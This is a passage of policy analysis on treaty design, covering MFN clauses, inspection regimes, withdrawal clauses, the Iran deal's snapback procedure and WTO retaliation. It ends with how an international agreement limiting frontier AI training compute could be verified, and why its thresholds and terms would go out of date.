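Trade ministers discussed these issues in Yaoundé, Cameroon, at the end of March 2026. They had a draft declaration and a work plan on reform but ran out of time before adopting either. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blamed Brazil and Turkey, which had blocked a longer ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, and claimed that all members had endorsed the reform agenda. The conference chair recommended that members adopt the draft in Geneva by May. The draft was a plan for further talks, so adopting it would not have changed the MFN clause.

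In June the members appointed ambassadors to lead separate talks, one of which covers "foundational issues" such as non-discrimination. By October participants still disagreed about whether to revisit existing rules, according to the WTO (2026). Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) describes the talks as having many ideas but little prospect of agreement, and gives the next ministerial conference, due in 2028, as the target for some kind of outcome.

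After a meeting of G20 trade ministers in early October, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer still complained that the MFN principle would oblige the United States to treat Britain and China the same. IANS's *US Trade Representative calls for MFN reform, questions WTO* (2026) also reports his view that members were already departing from the principle in practice. Further departures are more likely than a formal change, because a single member can block an amendment, and a government that breaks the rule risks little while the WTO's appeal body cannot hear cases.

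### Terms the parties did not expect

A government bound by a most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause can work out what it will cost to extend a tariff cut to other countries. The effects of MFN clauses in investment treaties, which usually contain them too, can be harder to predict, because investors have used these clauses to claim legal rights from treaties their own governments never signed.

Emilio Maffezini, an Argentine investor, had a dispute with Spain over a chemical plant in Galicia. The treaty between Argentina and Spain required investors to take a dispute to the local courts for 18 months before starting arbitration, while Spain's treaty with Chile required only six months of negotiation. The treaty with Argentina also promised investors treatment no less favourable "in all matters" than Spain gave investors from other countries, and Maffezini argued that this entitled him to the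 shorter route. In January 2000 the tribunal agreed and let his case proceed.

The *Maffezini* tribunal tried to limit the effect of its decision by suggesting that an investor could not use an MFN clause to avoid a condition that reflected important public policy, such as a duty to exhaust all remedies in local courts. But the treaties did not list such policies, so other governments could not be sure which of their own conditions investors could still avoid.

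Five years later, another tribunal decided differently in *Plama v. Bulgaria*. Plama, a Cypriot company, had bought a Bulgarian oil refinery. Bulgaria's treaty with Cyprus allowed arbitration only over the amount of compensation for expropriation, and Plama wanted to import the broader arbitration rights in Bulgaria's other treaties. The tribunal refused and held that an MFN clause could import consent to arbitration only if the parties had clearly meant it to. It noted that Bulgaria and Cyprus had discussed widening their arbitration clause in 1998, which would have made little sense if the MFN clause had already widened it.

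The facts of the two cases also differed. Maffezini wanted to skip a waiting period before arbitration that Spain had already accepted, while Plama wanted a type of arbitration that Bulgaria had never offered Cypriot investors. Later tribunals have not settled on either approach, and no common appeal court can choose between them.

Investors have also used MFN clauses to claim substantive promises from other treaties. White Industries, an Australian company, spent about nine years trying to get Indian courts to enforce an award against the state-owned Coal India. India's treaty with Australia did not promise effective legal remedies, but its treaty with Kuwait did. In 2011 a tribunal applied the Kuwaiti promise through the Australian treaty's MFN clause and found that India had broken it.

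India left the MFN clause out of its 2015 model treaty and gave notice to end most of its existing investment treaties. Canada and the EU kept an MFN clause in their 2016 trade agreement but excluded dispute procedures from it. They also specified that a promise in another treaty does not count as better treatment by itself, so an investor has to point to something the host government has done. Other governments have adopted similar wording.

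Older most-favoured-nation (MFN) clauses make treaty promises harder to narrow. If a government renegotiates one treaty to remove a promise, investors may be able to borrow the same promise from another treaty. The government then has to revise all its treaties or drop the MFN clause.

### Japan and Euratom

Governments have made similar demands for equal treatment in nuclear inspections. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear authority, already ran its own inspections when governments signed the NPT in 1968. Its members without nuclear weapons wanted to keep that system and avoid a full second set of inspections by the IAEA. Under the agreement they signed in 1973, the IAEA could observe Euratom's inspections and use the results, though it kept the right to make its own checks.

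Japan had a growing nuclear industry that competed with Europe's. When it signed the NPT in February 1970, it declared that its safeguards agreement must not put it at a disadvantage to other parties, whether those parties negotiated individually or as a group. It did not ratify until June 1976. Equal treatment on inspections was one of the government's stated conditions, but other concerns also contributed to the delay, including opposition within the governing party to giving up the option of nuclear weapons.

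Japan's 1977 agreement with the IAEA gave it terms similar to Euratom's. The IAEA would use inspections by Japan's national authority, as it did Euratom's, provided the Japanese system was comparably independent and technically effective. This was closer to a conditional MFN clause, since Japan had to build up its own inspections to get the same treatment.

In a 2009 agreement on nuclear cooperation with the United States, the United Arab Emirates agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. In return, the United States promised terms no less favourable than those it gave any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If a neighbour gets a better deal, the Emirates can ask for talks on amending the agreement, but they do not automatically gain the right to enrich. Saudi Arabia has refused to rule out enrichment, so an American agreement that allows Saudi enrichment could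 lead the Emirates to ask for the same.

### Equal treatment and later changes

Equal treatment can mean that a group of countries has to decide together on a change in inspections. By 1980 the IAEA needed a way to inspect plants that enrich uranium in gas centrifuges. Operators did not want inspectors in the centrifuge halls, partly because competitors might learn how the machines worked. Australia, Japan, the United States and the three owners of the European company Urenco (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands) negotiated a common approach with the IAEA and Euratom.

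The group finished in 1983 and accepted a limited number of short-notice visits to the centrifuge halls, which inspectors could reach within about two hours of asking. Britain and the United States took part although the NPT did not oblige them to accept inspections. Their participation made it easier for their competitors to agree, since none of these countries would have wanted to open its halls first and hope the others would follow.

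Although Japan had demanded equality with Europe, it accepted at least one later change first. Its Additional Protocol, which widened inspectors' access, entered into force in December 1999, while Euratom's members without nuclear weapons brought theirs into force only in April 2004. Japan was building a large plant to separate plutonium from spent fuel, so it had a strong interest in reassuring other countries. It could also expect fewer routine inspections in return. A state that sees benefits like these may accept heavier inspections than its competitors, at least for a time.

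The IAEA met more resistance when it wanted to inspect some states differently from others. Under its plan to evaluate each state as a whole, two countries with similar plants might receive different numbers of inspections. Russia and several other governments objected that this would let the IAEA discriminate for political reasons. In 2014 the IAEA responded with six factors it would consider, such as a state's nuclear fuel cycle and the technical ability of its own control system. This gave governments a common standard for questioning how the IAEA treated them.

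### Where the comparison with trade breaks down

A most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause in a trade agreement is meant to spread lower tariffs, and a similar clause for states under inspection would spread lighter checks. Suppose an agency visits each of ten states twelve times a year. One state installs cameras that send the agency continuous data, and the agency cuts its visits there to six. Under an unconditional clause, the other nine could also claim six. If they all did, total visits would fall from 120 to 60, although only one state had installed cameras. A conditional clause would avoid this by limiting the reduction to states that installed the same equipment.

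Equal treatment does not spread stricter inspections in the same way. If one state agrees to twenty visits, the other nine still have to accept only twelve. If the agency wants to inspect one state more often, that state can also ask why it should accept more visits than the others. An unconditional most-favoured-nation clause therefore makes inspections easier to loosen than to tighten.

The effect reverses if the inspecting countries hold the right to equal treatment. Suppose A promises its rival B access to its military sites at least as good as any other country's. If A later lets its ally C make twenty visits a year instead of ten, B can demand twenty as well. The extra visits by C may do A almost no harm, but the same visits by B could help it plan an attack. In trade, A can estimate the cost of passing on a tariff cut from the value of its imports. With inspections, the harm depends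 on who B is and what its inspectors might learn, so A may refuse C the extra visits to avoid having to grant them to B.

It is also harder to decide whether two states are alike than whether two goods are. A customs officer can usually compare a machine tool from B with one from C. Two states that each receive twelve visits are formally treated the same, but inspectors will learn far more about a state with three nuclear sites than about one with sixty. An inspection agreement can avoid some of this difficulty by promising the same rules for all facilities of the same type, instead of the same number of visits to every state.

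## Suspension, withdrawal and penalties for breaking terms

A government that dislikes a term and cannot get it changed may withdraw from the agreement, suspend it, or stop complying with that term. It first has to consider how long it must wait to leave, which benefits it will lose, how its partners will retaliate, and whether they will trust its next promise. Stopping inspections is often easier than leaving, because a government can turn inspectors away in a day and let them back later.

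### Notice periods and reasons for leaving

Most agreements allow withdrawal. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal clauses in 70 per cent of a random sample of agreements and escape clauses in 19 per cent. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent of the sample, had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no time limit.

In *Exit, No Exit* (2010), Koremenos and Nau studied how much notice a state must give before leaving an agreement. The most common notice periods were twelve and six months, according to Helfer, and some clauses rule out withdrawal until the treaty has been in force for a set number of years. Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods in agreements that each party would be tempted to break while the others complied. In such agreements, notice gives the remaining parties time to prepare before the departing state is free to act.

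In Finke's data on 86 agreements, a notice period of four months falls at the 28th percentile, so roughly seven in ten require more. Several arms treaties require less, including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and New START, which all set three months. Governments probably prefer short periods in arms treaties because they do not want to remain under a limit for a year after discovering a new threat. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, but its parties needed years to build a battleship, so they could accept a longer wait.

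Few treaties require a government to justify its withdrawal, but arms treaties often do. The usual clause allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, and requires it to describe those events in its notice. Because the withdrawing party decides whether this condition is met, the clause gives the other parties no means of refusing the withdrawal.

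Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. They involved only 191 of the 5,416 agreements he examined, or about 3.5 per cent. Some governments withdrew to replace an old treaty with a newer one, and others to gain leverage. The United States, for example, left the International Labour Organization in 1977 to press for changes and returned in 1980.

Notice rules can also delay a withdrawal until the government that sought it is about to leave office. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but countries could not give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and then had to wait another twelve months. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election he lost, and the country rejoined under Joe Biden 107 days later.

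### Three exits from arms treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles and had unlimited duration. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal, arguing that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. The United States left in June 2002. Russia responded by declaring that it would no longer observe START II, a treaty on multiple-warhead missiles that was signed in 1993 but had never entered into force.

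The ABM Treaty had no on-site inspections. Each side monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The first START treaty included a similar promise, provided for its own inspections, and stayed in force until 2009. The United States' withdrawal from the ABM Treaty therefore freed it from a limit on its weapons without depriving either country of much information about the other.

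North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 after the IAEA demanded a special inspection. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, and agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme while inspectors watched. In December 2002 it removed the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Many governments do not accept that this was a valid withdrawal, but their objection did not bring the inspectors back. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

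The INF Treaty also had unlimited duration, but its inspections ended in 2001, after thirteen years. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles too. Meetings of the treaty's commission settled neither complaint. In January 2019 Russia put the missile on display, but the United States objected that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at it. The following month the United States suspended the treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended it as well. The treaty ended on 2 August.

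| Exit | Notice | Verification before the exit | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States from the ABM Treaty, 2002 | Six months | Satellites only | Small, since satellites continued and START inspections did too |
| North Korea from the NPT, 2003 | One day, by North Korea's count | IAEA inspectors, until North Korea expelled them days earlier | North Korea denied any remaining duty to admit them |
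| End of the INF Treaty, 2019 | Six months | No inspections since 2001 | Ended the commission's role; no inspections were left to stop |

Longer notice would probably not have preserved inspections in any of these cases, but it might have given North Korea's neighbours more time to negotiate, as the 1993 notice did. The INF case also shows the risk of letting inspections expire before the limits they verify, although inspectors with access only to declared sites might not have found the Russian missile.

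A further drawback of suspending inspections in retaliation, as the United States did after Russia suspended New START, is that it gives the retaliating government no information about its rival's weapons. A retaliatory tariff at least gives some protection to the retaliating country's own industries.

### The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran

Iran agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. It accepted wider inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The plan was an unsigned political agreement with no withdrawal clause or notice period. The UN Security Council endorsed the plan in resolution 2231, which also set out how UN sanctions could return.

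The negotiators gave the terms different end dates.

| Term | How long it was to last |
|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium at the Natanz plant | 10 years |
| The Security Council's procedure for restoring sanctions | 10 years |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent, and a stockpile of no more than 300 kg | 15 years |
| Daily inspections at Natanz if the IAEA asked for them | 15 years |
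| Surveillance of centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |
| Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1 | No end date, though Iran still had to ratify the protocol |

This order was meant to let inspectors still see how fast Iran was adding centrifuges after the limits on them expired. But the power to restore UN sanctions, the other participants' strongest penalty for a violation, would end five years before the limit on enrichment.

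The deal also set a deadline for disputes about access. If the IAEA asked to visit an undeclared site, it had 14 days to reach an arrangement with Iran. If they failed to agree, a joint commission of the eight participants had seven days to advise on a solution, which required five votes. Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, the three European countries and the EU had five votes, so Russia and China could not block a request that those five supported.

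Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its commitments. He objected to the end dates on the deal's nuclear limits, among other things, and restored American sanctions in two stages that year. European governments stayed in the deal, but European companies left Iran to avoid American penalties. Iran therefore lost most of the benefits it had expected while its own obligations continued.

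Iran waited a year before breaking the limits. From July 2019 it exceeded the stockpile limit, then the enrichment limit, and later resumed enrichment at its underground plant at Fordow. Inspectors still had full access and reported each step. Iran probably wanted the breaches reported, since visible breaches put pressure on Europe to restore Iran's economic benefits.

Iran began to cut access only after its parliament required this by law in December 2020, days after assassins killed a leading nuclear scientist. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped all monitoring beyond its comprehensive safeguards agreement. Cameras continued recording for a time, but Iran kept the footage and promised to hand it over only if the United States lifted sanctions. In June 2022, after the IAEA's Board criticised it, Iran removed 27 cameras. The IAEA could then no longer work out how many centrifuges Iran had built.

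Withdrawing also damaged the United States' reputation and made a new agreement harder to reach. In talks on reviving the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that a later president would not withdraw, which Biden could not give. The talks also stalled over sanctions and IAEA investigations.

### The reversed veto

New UN sanctions need nine votes in the fifteen-member Security Council, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Russia or China could therefore have protected Iran after a violation. Resolution 2231 avoided this by changing the question put to the vote. The procedure, known as snapback, worked as follows:

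1. A participant in the deal notified the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance".
2. A 30-day period began. If no member proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, the Council's president had to propose one.
3. That resolution needed nine votes and no veto.
4. If it failed, the earlier sanctions returned when the 30 days ended.

Because the sanctions would return by default, a permanent member could use its veto to bring them back, and Russia and China could not veto their return.

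The United States tried to start the procedure in August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected the attempt, mostly because they no longer considered the United States a participant. The procedure had no rule for deciding who was a participant.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, on 28 August 2025. They had to act soon because their power to do so would end on 18 October. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes, so it would have failed even without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed. According to the United Nations' *Security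 Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, the sanctions returned on 27 September and included an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and freezes on financial assets.

Russia and China maintain that the UN sanctions on Iran never returned. In a Security Council debate in March 2026, Russia argued that the United States had given up its rights by leaving the deal and that the Europeans had lost theirs by breaking it. Russia also claims that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council no longer has the subject under consideration, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). China also considers the matter closed, according to Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*.

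Whether Resolution 2231 expired on schedule depends on whether the Europeans had the right to trigger snapback, because a valid snapback would have taken effect three weeks before the resolution was due to end. The Europeans have the better case. The resolution required only a notification by a participant, and unlike the United States, the Europeans had never left the deal. Russia's complaint still has some merit, because in October 2023 the Europeans kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift. But the resolution did not require participants to be in compliance themselves before using snapback, and no court is likely to decide the question.

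Formally restoring the sanctions has proved easier than enforcing them. The reversed veto applied only to the sanctions' return. Council members must still agree on a chair for the sanctions committee, and extending the mandate of its expert panel requires an ordinary resolution. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that Russia and China had rejected all eight experts UN staff proposed for the panel. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed the extension of its mandate, although eleven members supported it. The committee still had no chair and could not work.

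Britain insisted that the sanctions still bind every country. But the governments best placed to trade arms with Iran deny this, and the UN now has no panel to investigate them. Negotiators who make a penalty apply unless countries vote to block it would therefore also need to protect the bodies that monitor compliance with it.

### Inspections in Iran since 2025

Iran had already shut inspectors out of its main sites by the time the sanctions returned. Israel began bombing these sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. In early September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void after snapback.

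War broke out again on 28 February 2026, with further attacks on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November the IAEA still could not locate 440.9 kg of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, or about 8,600 kg enriched to lower levels. It reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of this material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

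Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost every day. In the three months before the November report, they made two visits, both to the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. They have never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the IAEA as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material.

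Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It points out that attacks twice followed IAEA findings, and it accuses its enemies of using inspections as legal cover. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the IAEA's Board on 19 November that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Iran's legal position is weak, because its safeguards agreement stays in force as long as Iran belongs to the NPT and contains no exception for threats of war. Its fear is easier to understand, because inspectors who find the missing uranium would also show its enemies where to bomb. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security.

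Snapback probably made the loss of access in June 2025 harder to reverse, though it cannot have caused it. Iran gave up the Cairo arrangement in response, and the Europeans had used their strongest threat. They can no longer offer to hold the sanctions back, and lifting them would take a new resolution that the United States, Britain or France could veto. The bombing had given Iran separate reasons to refuse access, so inspections might have stayed limited even without snapback.

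### Authorised retaliation at the WTO

The WTO also uses a reversed default for adopting panel rulings. Under the earlier GATT system, rulings needed consensus, so a losing government could block the ruling against it. Since 1995, WTO members have adopted a ruling unless all of them agree to reject it, which is very unlikely because the winning government would have to agree.

A government that loses a World Trade Organization dispute gets a reasonable period to comply, usually no more than 15 months. If it does not comply, the two sides try to agree on compensation. If they fail, the winner can ask for permission to suspend trade concessions, which the members can refuse only by consensus. The suspension must be equivalent to the harm, and arbitrators set the amount if the two sides disagree. The winner must end the suspension once the loser complies.

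In 2002 arbitrators let the EU retaliate by up to about $4 billion a year against American tax breaks for exporters. The EU began charging extra duties of 5 per cent in March 2004 and raised them by one percentage point each month. Congress repealed the tax breaks that October. Small countries have less success. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to suspend $21 million a year in American intellectual property rights because the United States restricted online gambling. Antigua has not done so, and the United States has kept the restrictions.

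The system depends on a working appeal court. The Appellate Body had seven members and needed three to hear a case. From 2017 the United States blocked new appointments, complaining that the body had exceeded its authority. Since 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to take new cases. But either side can still file an appeal, and member governments cannot adopt a panel ruling while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore block a ruling, as it could before 1995. Governments have filed roughly 30 such appeals.

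In 2020 the EU, China and others agreed to send appeals against each other to arbitrators, as a substitute for the WTO's appeals body. The United States never joined. In 2021 the EU also gave itself the power to retaliate without WTO permission if an opponent blocks a ruling by appealing. The EU can therefore penalize violations again, but without the neutral arbitrators who kept retaliation in proportion to the harm.

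The WTO and the Iran deal both had automatic penalties that depended on a body which could stop working. Russia and China disabled the sanctions committee by refusing to approve appointments, and the United States did the same to the WTO's Appellate Body. These moves left resolution 2231 and WTO rules unchanged.

### Do stronger penalties make terms last?

Expecting a heavier penalty gives a government less reason to break a term, but it also gives a government that cheats more reason to keep inspectors away from the evidence. Suppose a government can gain 6 by cheating. Inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching it, or 10 per cent if it blocks them, which brings a separate penalty.

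| Penalty for cheating | Penalty for blocking | Net gain from cheating under inspection | Net gain from blocking and cheating | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | Cheats under inspection |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Blocks inspectors and cheats |
| 20 | 3 | −4 | 1 | Blocks inspectors and cheats |
| 20 | 5 | −4 | −1 | Complies |

In this example, raising the penalty for cheating from 5 to 20 leads the government to hide its violation rather than comply. It complies once the penalty for blocking verification is also high enough. The example assumes that others can tell deliberate obstruction from a real safety problem or a dispute about the rules, which is often difficult.

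Heavy penalties could also keep honest governments out of an agreement. For example, a government that intends to comply might value the agreement at 0.8 but fear a 5 per cent chance that others will wrongly accuse and punish it. It would join if the penalty were 10, because its expected loss of 0.5 is less than 0.8, but would stay out if the penalty were 20, because its expected loss would rise to 1.

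The evidence on joining is mixed. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, examined 619 environmental agreements with data mainly from 2004 to 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, although few agreements had them. This fits the idea that governments value a promise more if their partners cannot leave suddenly. States were also more likely to sign agreements with the type of withdrawal clause they had accepted before, so habit may matter too. But longer notice is a much milder burden than sanctions, and governments may accept it more readily in an environmental agreement than in an arms treaty.

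Security agreements tend to avoid written penalties. Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements in Koremenos' *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016) contain formal punishment provisions, but a much smaller share of security agreements do. Governments may fear that such provisions would keep important states out. They may also see no need for them, since a powerful state can punish a rival without permission. Both explanations are consistent with the figures.

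The cases only partly support the claim that penalties lead states to cut inspections first. North Korea and Russia did stop inspections before leaving the NPT or letting New START expire, but neither treaty listed automatic penalties. Iran faced the strongest written penalty of the three, yet it broke the limits for more than a year and a half before cutting inspectors' access. Bargaining explains this pattern better than fear of a penalty. Each government wanted something from its opponents, and stopping inspections pressured those opponents without the expense of building more weapons.

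The severity of the snapback penalty may also have protected Iran at first. The procedure restored either every earlier UN sanction or none, which was too harsh a response to a missing camera or a refused visit. The Europeans waited four and a half years after Iran reduced access in February 2021 to trigger it. A smaller penalty for each refused inspection, applied within weeks, might have been easier to use.

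## Why verification terms for AI training would go out of date

New START's limit of 1,550 warheads allowed each side about as much destructive force when the treaty expired as when it began. An agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, would probably limit computation instead. The same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, so a limit could lose its effect even if every party obeyed it. Governments have not made such an agreement, so the evidence for this comes from engineering studies and estimates of technical progress.

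Developers train a model by processing text and other data on thousands of specialised chips, which adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Inference means running the finished model. Developers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which an agreement would prohibit a training run or require that it be monitored.

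### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapt a framework that the IAEA uses for nuclear safeguards. Inspectors would have to establish that:

- the state has declared every large group of AI chips;
- the declared chips are not doing large jobs that the state left out;
- the declared jobs took place as described;
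- those jobs obeyed the agreement's rules.

"Large" here means thousands of high-end chips running for months. A government that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a false description of a computing job but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the government will hide a data centre.

Inspectors could check the second and third points by accounting for computation much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. The operator declares jobs that used 6.9 million of those chip-hours, and inspectors confirm them, leaving 300,000 unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. The unexplained hours are far too few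 for a run of that size, so inspectors can accept the gap.

### The methods and how ready they are

Inspectors first have to find the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that tracking chips from the factory will work better than searching for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites, check their serial numbers and install cameras. Governments could start this within a year if they granted access. But companies have already sold millions of chips without a central record of where they went.

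Chips could also report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places. Each chip would need a secret key that its owner could not extract, because an owner with the key could make another machine impersonate the chip. Scher and Thiergart thought secure versions of this method were at least two years away.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check what the chips are doing. Any one of them could in principle be enough to verify compliance, and using them together would cover the gaps in each.

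| Method | What it needs | Readiness | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips that run only approved software and keep signed records | Versions exist, but are probably hackable | Flaws in a finished chip often cannot be repaired |
| Taps on the network between chips | Devices that both sides have examined | Needs development | The best versions require redesigned network hardware |
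| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Sensors, plus trusted computers to re-run samples | Unsolved technical problems | Imprecise, so small violations can escape |
| Whistleblower programmes | Protected contact between staff and inspectors | Could start soon | A small, loyal team may keep a secret |
| Interviews with staff | Access to employees | Could start soon | People may lie convincingly |
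| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts and cyber operations | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Several of these methods involve the developer's weights and code, which a rival would want to copy. One solution is a small computing centre that both sides secure. The inspectors supply and guard the chips, while the host controls what information leaves the building. Inspectors could re-run random segments of a declared training run there and learn only whether the results matched. This would ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, but each government would have to trust hardware that the other might have tampered with.

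Chip security has a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies. If inspectors discovered a flaw in the hardware itself, owners might have to replace the chips. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

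In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for a treaty are the least mature. For example, meters built into chips to count operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Software that recognises AI training from a computer's activity is further along, and was 95 per cent accurate in one set of tests. But the users in those tests were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to disguise their work.

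Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler method that could work with existing chips. Operators would divide the chips into pods of about 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. The limit would also prevent some legitimate uses, such as generating video.

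Inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes are the most realistic starting point for verification. Interviews and whistleblower programmes depend on large workforces. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If AI systems take over more of the engineering, a government could run a secret project with fewer people who might reveal it.

### Which terms age fastest

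A compute threshold and a limit on cluster size would steadily go out of date, because both depend on how much computation a given capability requires. Scher and Thiergart calculate that if this requirement falls threefold a year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 in 2024. An agreement would probably exempt small clusters (groups of chips that work together) from monitoring to spare universities and small companies. This exemption goes out of date even faster than the threshold when chips also improve. They estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress, this means a fixed budget achieves almost four times as much each year as the year before.

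Chip definitions go out of date more slowly, but governments still have to revise them. The United States introduced its export controls on AI chips in October 2022 and changed them a year later. Counting chips can also understate growth in computing power. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the manufacturer Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their combined computing power doubled. The average chip shipped was about 20 per cent more powerful. Baker and colleagues avoid fixing a particular chip as the standard because today's industrial hardware may later become consumer hardware. The looser phrase "high-end AI chips" will last longer, but governments could argue about what it covers.

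Other terms may work well for years and then fail quickly. Most frontier training happens at one or a few huge sites, which satellites can see. In distributed training, developers link many smaller sites instead. A government could spread 100,000 H100s over 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be hard to pick out among the world's data centres. Even if this cost 30 per cent more than a single site, a government determined to cheat could afford it.

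Inspectors could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, which would bring more universities and companies under inspection. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) also suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic that distributed training creates.

The distinction between training and inference could fail in a similar way. An agreement that restricts only training depends on a model's abilities being mostly fixed once training ends. But reasoning models give better answers when they run for longer, so developers can gain capability through inference. They can also improve a finished model with further training that uses much less computation than the original run.

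The change would be greater if somebody had already trained a dangerous model. Training it might have taken 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few would be enough to run it. Barnett points out that the owner could not prove it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference as well as training, including on clusters too small for the original agreement to cover.

| Term | What makes it out of date | How it ages |
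|---|---|---|
| Size of exempt clusters | Better algorithms and faster chips | Steadily, faster than the threshold |
| Compute threshold | Better algorithms and training data | Steadily, with a twofold drift in roughly two to eight months |
| Definition of an AI chip | New designs, or pooled consumer hardware | Probably within a few years |
| Reliance on large sites | Distributed training | In jumps, as methods improve |
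| Line between training and inference | Gains from inference, or a dangerous model that already exists | In jumps, possibly overnight |

### The drift of a fixed threshold

Suppose algorithmic progress divides the computation needed for a given capability by g each year. After T years, a training run at a fixed threshold achieves what would have required gᵀ times as much computation when the parties signed. To keep the same capability out of reach, the parties would have to divide the threshold by gᵀ, which means halving it every ln 2 / ln g years.

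| g | Drift after one year | Drift after three years | Time to a twofold drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3-fold | 27-fold | 7.6 months |
| 6 | 6-fold | 216-fold | 4.6 months |
| 16 | 16-fold | 4,096-fold | 3 months |
| 60 | 60-fold | 216,000-fold | 2 months |

The procedures in older agreements are slow by this standard. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took almost 20 months to add the Novichok agents to their list. Over 20 months, a compute threshold would drift about 6-fold if g were 3, and about 920-fold if g were 60.

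Parties could make the threshold last longer by setting it well below the level they consider dangerous. If they set it 100 times lower, the margin would last a little over four years at g = 3 but only 13 or 14 months at g = 60. They would also give up a larger number of useful models from the first day.

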